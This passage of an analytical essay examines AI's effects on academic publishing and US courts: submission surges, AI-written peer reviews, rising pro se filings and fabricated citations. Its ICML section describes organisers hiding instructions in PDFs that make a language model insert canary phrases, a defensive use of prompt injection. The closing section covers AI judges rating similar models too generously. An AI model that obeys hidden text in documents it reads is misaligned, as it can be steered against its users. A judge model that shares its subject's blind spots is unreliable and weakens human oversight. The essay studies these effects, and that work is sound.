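|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

An invitation to revise is the usual route to publication. Light AI use made no clear difference, since the gap between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. Editors desk-rejected 62% of papers scoring above 30% and 43% of those scoring below it, a gap of 19 percentage points. (The article's text gives nearly 30, which fits only the most AI-heavy group.) The 3.2% in the last row will probably rise a little, because about a third of that group's papers sent to reviewers had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise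 when the editors counted.

Papers with more AI writing did significantly worse overall, but not when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Presumably few authors had papers of both kinds, so this test could have missed a real effect of AI writing on rejection. Still, the result suggests that authors whose papers were weaker anyway, or a poor fit for the journal, tend to use more AI.

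The editors doubt that they and their colleagues were rejecting papers for looking AI-written. Their view is plausible for 2023 but less so for 2026, because experienced readers can partly recognize AI prose, as the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did.

AI didn't visibly help teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries, who had the most to gain from it. Their desk-rejection rate was about 32 points higher than that of other teams with similar readability and AI scores. AI writing was associated with more desk rejections for these teams as much as for others. Among papers sent to reviewers, it was associated with more rejections only for the other teams.

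The filter still works at *Organization Science*, but it takes a lot more labor. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, all volunteers. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Few journals can recruit that many editors. Dahl points out that many of the fastest-growing journals on ScholarOne are small, with part-time editors and little support.

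In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, explains why these submissions take time to reject. She says AI gives them a "sheen" that makes them sound better, although "the underlying argument isn't quite there." An editor has to follow the argument to notice that it is weak.

### When complex writing became a bad sign

*Organization Science* can show how many papers it received, but not how many each author wrote. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv and two similar sites, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science, law and the humanities. They treated an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract showed statistical traces of AI. They then compared how that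 author's output changed from that point with the output of similar authors whose abstracts showed no such traces.

AI users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted 43% to 89% more depending on the site. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more. The difference makes sense if AI saves the most effort for people writing in a second language.

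These estimates may be too high. Authors can be identified as AI users only when they post a paper, so their recorded adoption date is likely to fall in a productive period. Those who post often also have more chances of being flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. On the other hand, the data end in mid-2024, and today's models can do far more of the work.

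The study's other main result was that more complex prose went with a higher chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity with the same Flesch score, reversed so that higher values meant more complex prose. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

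Spence's model predicts that once anyone can produce sophisticated prose, the link between such prose and publication should disappear. Here the link reversed, most likely because complexity now indicates how much of the text the AI wrote. An author who used AI to fix a few sentences would have simpler prose than one who let it write everything, and probably a better paper.

The two studies disagree about what complex prose indicated before AI. Gartenberg and colleagues treat a low Flesch readability score as bad writing, and papers that were easier to read did slightly better at their journal. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the same low score was a mildly good sign before AI. Fields differ in how much technical vocabulary they need, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Either way, editors should no longer take dense, confident prose as a hint of expertise.

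Not all the effects were bad. AI users in this study cited somewhat newer and less famous work and were 12% more likely to cite books. The amount of AI writing varies a lot by field. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, but no more than 9% of papers in mathematics or in the *Nature* group of journals.

### Papers made from public health data

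AI can help with the analysis as well as the prose, and large public datasets make this easier. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has for decades collected data on blood tests, diets and diagnoses from a sample of Americans, and anyone can download it. A researcher can pick one exposure, such as a vitamin level, and one condition, such as depression, then test whether they are associated and write up the result in a standard format.

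Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, counted 341 such papers that used NHANES data. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 before the year was over. When the researchers corrected the findings of 28 papers on depression for the number of associations tested, only 13 of the 28 remained statistically significant.

The correction is necessary because some pairs will look connected by chance. With 200 exposures and 50 conditions, there are 10,000 possible pairs. Even if none were really connected, about 500 would pass the usual test of statistical significance, which has a 5% false positive rate. Each could become a paper with real data and correct calculations. A reviewer checking one submission at a time could rerun the numbers, get the same answer and still miss the problem, because nothing in the paper shows how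 many other pairs somebody tried first.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. The increase began in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was available, so templates and paper mills (companies that sell ready-made papers to researchers) probably started it. But AI makes the same work easy for people who would never buy a paper. Dahl argues that using AI also feels more innocent, because an author can think of it as help with the writing, while hiring a paper mill means finding a vendor, paying and knowing that you have crossed a line.

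### Why reviewers turn to AI

Reviewers have less reason than authors to do careful work. A good paper can get its author a job, but a good review mostly benefits the editor, the authors and later readers. The reviewer is unpaid and gains little reputation, since the authors don't know who wrote the review. Verma notes that early-career researchers, who are already overburdened, do much of this work.

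Careful reviewing takes hours, but Gartenberg and colleagues say that a reviewer using AI can submit a report in minutes. Reviews follow a predictable format, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, so an AI-written one looks normal. Until recently, a reviewer who submitted one faced almost no risk of punishment.

Researchers can decline a journal's invitation to review, and more of them now do. At many machine-learning conferences, authors have to review other papers in return for having their own considered, and all the reviews are due at about the same time. Overwork therefore probably leads to refusals at journals and careless reviews at conferences. These conferences also have to recruit many reviewers quickly. AAAI tripled its review committee to 28,000 for 2026, so at least two-thirds of the members hadn't served the year before. Organizers can't know many of them personally,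 so most reviewers are effectively anonymous even to the organizers.

Silverchair found that 53% of the reviewers it surveyed said they use AI for review tasks, most of them without guidance from the publisher. These uses range from looking up an unfamiliar method to having a model write the whole report.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR and *Organization Science*

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can test them for AI-generated text. In November 2025, Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, ran it on all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference and classed about 21%, or roughly 16,000, as fully AI-generated. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* attributes the figure to the conference, but it came from Pangram, which benefits commercially from an alarming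 number.

False alarms are unlikely to explain much of it. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, that would account for at most 758 of the 16,000, and Desai and colleagues found a much lower rate for a later version. The meaning of "fully AI-generated" is less clear. The detector can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely, jotted down objections in rough English and asked a model to write them up from one who uploaded the file and read neither the paper nor the review.

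ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the 21% isn't a count of violations. Pangram classed only about 1% of the submitted papers as fully AI-generated, which fits the incentives, since people took more trouble over their own papers than over their reviews of other people's.

By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were much harder to read but about the same length. They focused more on theory and less on data, and as a group they covered a narrower range of topics. The shift away from data is a problem if papers increasingly look good on the surface but have flaws in their data. However, the researchers measured this shift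 by counting words such as "framework" and "sample", which is only a rough guide to what a review is about.

These reviews didn't seem to change decisions, since papers whose reviews had more AI writing were no more or less likely to be rejected. In Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review*, Gartenberg says editors read such reviews without knowing that AI wrote them, and "they're not informing the editor's ultimate recommendation." If that's right, the journal is safe from bad AI reviews for now, but the editor does the reviewer's job as well. Finding out whether AI reviews are worse at finding errors, or favor papers written with AI, would take different evidence.

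### ICML's hidden phrases

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went beyond measuring AI use and punished it. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe what they did as organizers of the 2026 conference.

ICML had two rules for reviewers. Policy A banned language models. Policy B allowed them for understanding the paper and related work and for polishing the review. Reviewers said which they preferred, and the organizers assigned Policy A only to those who chose it or said either was fine. Authors could also require Policy A reviewers for their own papers, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Anyone named on such a paper had to be willing to review without AI too, so some reviewers may have accepted the ban because a co-author wanted it for their paper.

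To catch violations, the organizers drew up a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF that a language model would read but a person wouldn't see, telling the model to include both phrases in the review. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to a model and used what it wrote. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false alarm among all the Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review.

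ICML found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 people. Of these, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged.

ICML rejected each paper because of how one of its authors had reviewed somebody else's paper, but news coverage has muddled this. Semafor's report begins by saying that the papers' authors used AI, which sounds as if AI had written the rejected papers. Some of those papers may have been excellent, and their other authors lost out even if they had done nothing wrong.

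The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, and they certainly undercount AI use because they include none from reviewers under Policy B. Under Policy A, the trap caught only people who gave a model the PDF and left the phrases in. A reviewer could avoid it by pasting in plain text or rewriting the output, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The people caught had agreed to the ban, could have asked for the other policy, and didn't take simple precautions. Rule-breakers who were more careful probably outnumbered them, though nobody has counted.

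The commentary *AI's latest casualty* infers that the 51 repeat offenders in effect let a chatbot do their thinking. This is reasonable to suspect, but the phrases prove only that a model produced some of the text. Agarwal and colleagues state that they make no claim about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### What began before ChatGPT

The shortage of reviewers began before AI writing, though AI may have made it worse by adding papers. Across six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, according to a study that Achim cites. ScholarOne's decline was measured from 2018.

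Submissions to *Organization Science* were already growing before ChatGPT, and they jumped 20% during the pandemic. Mass-produced fraud also predates ChatGPT. Semafor says one publisher retracted 8,000 articles in 2023, most of which must have been written before ChatGPT could have helped. The doubling of submissions at AAAI partly reflects the growing number of people who work on AI. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields for that reason.

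Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is the main cause of the increase at their journal because papers with AI writing account for nearly all of it, but the count alone doesn't show this. If submissions rose from 100 a month to 142, and 82 of the 142 contained AI writing, at least 40 of those 82 would be replacing papers that people would once have written by hand. The other 42 could exist only because of AI, or could come from a growing field in which most people now happen to write with AI.

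Their stronger evidence concerns incentives. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. The researchers matched 48 of them with 48 schools that had published about as much before the ranking but responded less. After ChatGPT came out, monthly submissions per school rose by about 0.1 more in the first group than in the second. Nearly all of the difference came from papers with AI writing.

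General growth in the field should have affected both groups, so it does not easily explain the difference. The difference suggests that AI produces the most extra papers where people are under the most pressure to publish. But it amounts to only about five papers a month across the 48 schools, and the estimate becomes smaller and less certain without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

By a rough calculation, AI might account for about half of the recent growth in papers. Suppose half of all researchers started using AI between 2023 and 2025 and each then wrote 36% more papers, the figure for arXiv. Total output would be 18% higher by the end of that period, which adds a little under 6% a year to the old growth rate of 4% to 6%. The total of roughly 10% to 12% a year is not far below arXiv's 14% in 2025. AI's share may be larger now that models can do much of the analysis. It is harder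 to estimate AI's share of the 20% to 30% growth at the big publishers, because that growth includes resubmissions of rejected papers.

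## What happens in court when filings multiply and judges use AI too?

A journal can reject a weak paper on the day it arrives, but a court has to deal with almost every case filed. Courts have a protection that journals and employers lack, because most filings have an opponent with a strong motive to find flaws and tell the judge. Some people who file cases now use AI, as do some of their opponents and some judges.

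### Who is filing

Shah and Levy examined records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, going back to late 2004. They left out prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation, such as suits over product recalls. The share of pro se cases, in which people represent themselves, stayed close to 11% for most of that time and then rose.

| Year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
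|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2005–2022 | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

(The case figures are for fiscal years, which end in September. The last column uses calendar years and includes complaints written by lawyers.)

Nearly all the growth comes from people who chose to sue. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and about 39,200 in 2025, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell.

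Most of the new cases are also of types that people often handled without a lawyer (pro se) before AI. Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often that happened and split the list in two. The half they call simple includes civil rights, where 51% of cases used to be pro se, and foreclosure (31%). The complex half includes patents (3%) and insurance (5%). Since 2022 the pro se share has risen sharply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex one. The courts publish complaint templates for about 63% of the simple cases and for none of the complex ones.

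This pattern makes sense if AI is responsible. A language model can turn someone's account of losing a job into a passable complaint. A patent suit also takes expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence, which a chatbot can't supply.

In all but six states, people filed more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a new policy at one courthouse can't explain the growth.

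### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy argue that the increase in filings after 2022 is hard to explain without AI, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of courts or litigants without it, and they can only compare the present with the past. In their conclusion, they nonetheless call the increase "technology-driven", which is a stronger claim.

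Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers economic hardship as a rival explanation for the rise in pro se filings. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people with low incomes were falling behind on their loans. People in financial trouble can't afford lawyers, and they are more likely to have a foreclosure case than a patent case. The response also notes that pro se filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf cut back sharply in 2025, the year filings jumped the most.

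The concentration in simple cases doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. In Shah and Levy's model, a lawyer is worth *V* to a litigant, counting both a better expected result and the effort saved. The litigant goes without a lawyer if *V* is less than the lawyer's price, *p*. If AI reduces *V* by *a*, litigants whose *V* was between *p* and *p* + *a* stop hiring lawyers. That range includes many litigants in civil rights cases but few in patent cases. But if hardship made a lawyer feel more expensive by *a*, the same people would stop.

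Other evidence fits AI better than financial hardship. Debt mostly turns people into defendants, but pro se defendants became less common in federal court. And if more people were filing pro se because they could no longer afford lawyers, cases with lawyers should have fallen by about as much as pro se cases rose. Shah and Levy found no fall. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million federal filings, found that cases with lawyers fell by roughly 1,000 a quarter, while pro se plaintiffs filed about 2,300 more. So more than half of the additional pro se cases seem to be new, rather than cases that lawyers would otherwise have filed.

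The 52% increase in pro se filings from 2023 to 2025 is also larger than the rise around the last severe recession, even though there was no comparable recession this time. Georgetown Law puts the earlier increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Court statistics cited in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* show a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The retreat of federal agencies could explain some of the jump in 2025, but the pro se share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

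AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise in filings, either. In 2023, people without lawyers filed about 4,000 more cases than the long-run average, but the detector found AI text in only 2 of 200 sampled complaints. At that rate, all federal cases would include about 2,400 AI-written complaints, which is fewer than the 4,000 extra cases even if people without lawyers filed all of them. Two complaints are too few for a reliable estimate, and some people may have asked ChatGPT whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves. Still, something other than AI may have started the rise.

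Cohen-Sasson found that the share of cases from pro se plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT came out and by about 3 points a year afterward, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. There was no clear jump at the release, but a gradual acceleration is what one would expect from a tool that people take up over several years. AI is probably the main reason for the rise since 2024, but nobody has measured how many of these plaintiffs would have sued without it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes this point in Law360 Pulse, although the article's headline presents the matter as settled.

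### How many complaints did AI write?

The 18% for early 2026 is 36 complaints out of 200, so with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The sample also underrepresents pro se complaints because it comes from a public archive of court documents uploaded by users of a browser extension, most of whom are lawyers, journalists and researchers.

In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported on a study of 1,600 complaints from four state courts. Georgetown Law raises a good objection, that nobody had tested the study's detector on legal writing, although it wrongly describes all the complaints as pro se. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which gives a detector fewer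 cues, and the companies that make detectors may not have trained them on much of it.

To calibrate the detectors, the Stanford researchers needed legal filings that AI had certainly helped to write. They took them from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases where a judge criticized someone for citing authorities that don't exist. They added a set of controls, then estimated what share of filings looked more like the AI-assisted ones than like filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

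The researchers call their estimates conservative. That seems right, since they calibrated with filings from people who hadn't checked their citations, and more careful users of AI probably leave fewer traces.

Shah and Levy's 18% still has some value despite the range from 10% to 98%. Their detector flagged almost no complaints from before AI, so false alarms can't explain much of the later rise. If 18% is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high, because testing the detector on older complaints can't reveal the AI-written ones it missed.

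State courts handle more than 90% of American cases. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) describes a Stanford conference where panelists said that judges can have more than 100 cases in a morning and that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts because the fees are lower and the rules simpler. The Stanford figures show how people now write complaints in these courts, but not whether AI has increased the number of cases.

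### More paper in each case

Every motion, response, order and hearing date adds an entry to a case's docket. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case, using 54 federal districts with complete data. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were generating 158% more of these entries per court than before AI. Most of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3.

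Cases with lawyers also grew, from 18.2 entries each to 22.5, and they far outnumber pro se cases. By a rough calculation, they account for more than half of the added entries. Of every 100 cases before AI, 89 had lawyers and 11 did not. If the number with lawyers stays the same, 4.3 more entries in each adds about 380. The 11 pro se cases used to produce about 186 entries in total, and a 158% increase adds about 290.

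A pro se filing probably takes more of a judge's time than one from a lawyer, because courts read pro se filings generously and often have to explain the procedure. Even so, Georgetown Law has a point in objecting to a paper that presents people without lawyers as the burden.

The courts have kept up so far. Pro se cases filed from 2023 to 2025 took about as long to finish as those filed from 2015 to 2019. The records don't show how the courts managed this. Judges may be working longer hours, or giving each document less attention, which would make them more likely to miss errors.

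### Do these cases fail more often?

If the work of drafting used to deter people with strong cases as much as people with weak ones, easier drafting should bring in more of both, and the average case should be no weaker.

Shah and Levy's results fit this fairly well. They looked only at pro se cases that ended within 180 days, because recent cases that have already finished are usually quick ones, and comparing them with older cases of every length would be misleading. Judges dismissed 60% of these cases before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and other losses fell from 19% to 13%. Litigants without lawyers still won less than 1%. Dismissals and other losses together fell slightly, from 79% to 76%. But only about a third of pro se cases end that soon, and the slower ones could turn out differently.

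Cohen-Sasson found worse results for complaints that look AI-written. That study scored 12,842 pro se complaints on three features of style associated with AI, using complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold. The complaints were about civil rights or came from a broad category called "other statutory". Among those filed after ChatGPT's release and not written on a court form, about 14% had strong signs of AI, after allowing for false alarms. These are the outcomes, with the last two rows as reported by Law360 Pulse:

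| Outcome | Complaints with signs of AI | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff | 6.4% | 8.4% |

(These win rates are far above Shah and Levy's, so the two studies must define a win differently.)

The two studies' findings on dismissals can both be correct. If 14% of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to end in dismissal, the overall rate rises by only about one percentage point, which would be hard to see in a before-and-after comparison.

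It is less clear whether AI caused these complaints to fail. People with weak cases may rely on it more, perhaps because lawyers had already turned them down. Timing could also distort the comparison, because complaints with signs of AI tend to be newer and fewer of the newer cases have ended. Cohen-Sasson's own explanation, in Law360 Pulse, is that the work of drafting and lawyers' warnings that a case was weak used to stop such cases, whereas AI now does the drafting and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

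The complaints with signs of AI also cited more legal authorities. A judge might once have taken many citations as a sign that the plaintiff had done research. Now they are associated with a higher chance of dismissal, much as complex prose in scientific papers went from a mildly good sign to a bad one. These complaints came disproportionately from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, so habitual litigants filing more suits can't be the main explanation for the rise in filings.

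### People with a case and no lawyer

Some people who now file alone first tried to hire a lawyer. Nan Zhong wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son, but none of the roughly 80 lawyers and legal organizations he contacted took the cases. According to Law360 Pulse, he and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and at least one of the suits has partly survived a motion to dismiss. They probably would not have filed the complaints without AI.

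In Shah and Levy's counts, settlements of pro se cases within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is two or three extra dismissals for every extra settlement, which is no worse than the old ratio. A settlement usually means the plaintiff got something, though the records don't show how much. If AI is behind most of the increase, several hundred more people a quarter are getting a result they might never have had, which is a real gain in access to justice even though dismissals still outnumber settlements.

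A drafting tool doesn't replace a lawyer, though. James Tyminski, who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about an opponent without a lawyer who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the strength of a claim against his own side.

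### AI in judges' chambers

Shah and Levy treat the courts' capacity as fixed. One reason they give is that official guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. But many judges already use AI for other parts of the job.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on judges' use of AI. In December 2025 the researchers emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Judges preferred products made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's AI research tools, to general chatbots.

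The survey sampled judges at random, but those who replied may not be representative. If none of the judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, the share of users would be about 14%. That assumption is extreme, but judges who disapprove of AI, or who would rather not discuss their use of it, could easily have skipped the survey. Saxena reports the result as over 60% of federal judges, without mentioning this uncertainty.

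About a third of the judges surveyed allow their staff to use AI, 20% forbid it and 24% have no official policy. Nearly half said that the court administration had offered them no training. So judges presumably use AI on some filings that AI helped to write, but the survey had no question about how often.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In June 2025 a group of teachers, students and parents sued over a new Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) lists many fabrications in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that don't appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who don't appear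 in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already canceled programs because of the law.

The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. On July 23 the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version that carried the original date. The court refused the state's request to put the original back on the docket and called the mistakes "clerical". The original remained available because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

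The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that no such case exists. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation that same month.

In an October 2025 letter to a senator who had asked whether AI played a part, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the first order. An early draft had reached the docket without the usual review, which Wingate blamed on "a lapse in human oversight". Under the new procedure, a second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach a printout of every cited case.

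This explains the first order better than the second. The second was supposed to correct the mistakes of an unreviewed draft, but it still relied on a case that does not exist.

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer, and the state appealed. At the hearing, an appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On October 22, 2026, fifteen months after the first order, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and sent the case to a different judge, a step it rarely takes. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion refers to "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications".

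The opinion rests partly on AI and partly on its holding that Wingate misread Supreme Court precedent. One of the three appeals judges joined only the paragraph containing the result. The panel didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but the state can enforce it against the people who sued while that question is open.

### AI on both sides of a contract dispute

In another Mississippi case, Tom Withers, a lawyer, says the City of Aberdeen didn't pay him properly for legal work. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025) dated December 10, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi wrote that the court couldn't find some of the cases cited in each side's briefs. She listed six, four from the city and two from Withers, and told the lawyers to bring two copies of each to court.

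The court said in its order that it was acting on its own initiative, so apparently neither side had reported the other's invented cases. Withers's lawyers had even responded to a city brief that cited an invented case.

Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. One of Withers's lawyers admitted drafting with AI, and one of the city's lawyers admitted using an AI research tool. Each shared responsibility for the brief with a local colleague. Both colleagues told the court they didn't use AI in their own practices, but neither had checked the sources. The city's lawyer was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify anything AI produced.

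On June 8, 2026, Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and fined them. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI* quotes her calling it "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp." Withers and the city both lost their lawyers, though she accused neither of wrongdoing.

### When the opponent doesn't catch it

An invented case normally has to get past several people. Under Rule 11, whoever signs a federal filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. The opponent can look up the citations and has an incentive to expose a false one. The judge and clerks can look them up too, and the loser can appeal. Of these checks, only the court's own worked in Aberdeen.

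Charlotin's database gives a rough idea of how often somebody catches a fabrication. When Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the database had an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them written in 2025. ComplexDiscovery reported that a public database of such decisions, apparently the same one, had 2,022 by September 7, 2026. Some of that growth may come from judges looking harder, and the count leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed.

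Opponents are best at catching false statements about things they already know. Mississippi's lawyers didn't need research to see that the restraining order named the wrong plaintiffs, since they knew who was suing their clients. Somebody had to search for *Cousins* to discover that it didn't exist, but that takes only a minute or two. It takes much longer to read a real case and find that it doesn't support the point a brief cites it for, so opponents with little time probably miss more of these errors.

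In many cases there is no effective opponent. Georgetown Law describes companies that file debt suits in bulk and expect to win by default because the defendant never responds. A false statement in one of those complaints goes unnoticed unless the judge checks it. A defendant who responds without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case.

Busy trial judges also sometimes rely on the lawyers, asking one side to write a proposed order and then signing it. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted such an order, which contained bogus citations. An expert quoted in Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* expects more such cases, including criminal ones. Once the judge signs, the lawyer's mistake becomes the court's, and the other side has to persuade the judge to correct it or pay for an appeal. In *Fitch*, the state had the staff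 and money to do both, and it still took more than a year.

AI can also make checking cheaper. Zhong says he uses it to find improper citations and legal errors in the universities' briefs, work he would otherwise have needed a lawyer to do. That could give people without lawyers a better chance of catching a false claim, as long as their AI detects the mistakes the other side's AI makes.

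## Do AI reviewers miss the errors of AI authors?

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how often authors make them and how often the reviewer misses them. If 10% of papers contain a serious error and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 2% of papers get through with an error. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author and misses 70% of the errors, the share rises to 7%.

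Even if AI authors and reviewers share blind spots, they won't necessarily let through more errors than people do, because the total also depends on how often the author makes errors. If an AI author made errors in only 2% of papers and an AI reviewer missed 70% of those papers, 1.4% of all papers would pass review with errors. But the review would catch only 30% of the flawed papers, so it would be a poor safeguard.

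Blind spots also limit how much extra reviewers can help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of being missed. Suppose the average is 20%. If every error has that same chance, two reviewers together miss 4% of errors and three miss 0.8%. If reviewers instead always catch 80% of errors and never catch the other 20%, that 20% survives however many reviewers read the paper. Several copies of one model are probably closer to the second case than several people would be.

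The same paper argues that researchers have to measure a reviewer's miss rate on errors the author really makes. A reviewer could be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the kind a particular author tends to make.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model from another company gives an independent opinion. They used existing results for more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models made the same mistake.

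One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The other set covered 349 models and questions with up to ten options. In that set, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

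The 60% figure covers only questions that both the author and the reviewer get wrong, so it isn't the chance that an AI reviewer misses an error. Suppose the reviewer answers each question itself and approves the author's answer only if the two match. It then misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. If it gets half of the author's failed questions wrong, and gives the author's answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the errors.

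Some of these shared mistakes may have little to do with AI. A wrong answer can be tempting to anyone, including a human reviewer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. The answer key may also contain errors. Models that answered those questions correctly would be counted as making the same mistake, and this would affect the most accurate models most.

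*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Nine models then judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, though that model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The same judge marked 67% of a large Llama model's answers correct, though that model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions. All nine judges were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

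Judges can also be too harsh. Kim and colleagues found that a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks a correct answer wrong when it can't answer the question correctly itself. An AI reviewer weaker than the author may therefore reject good work as well as approve bad work.

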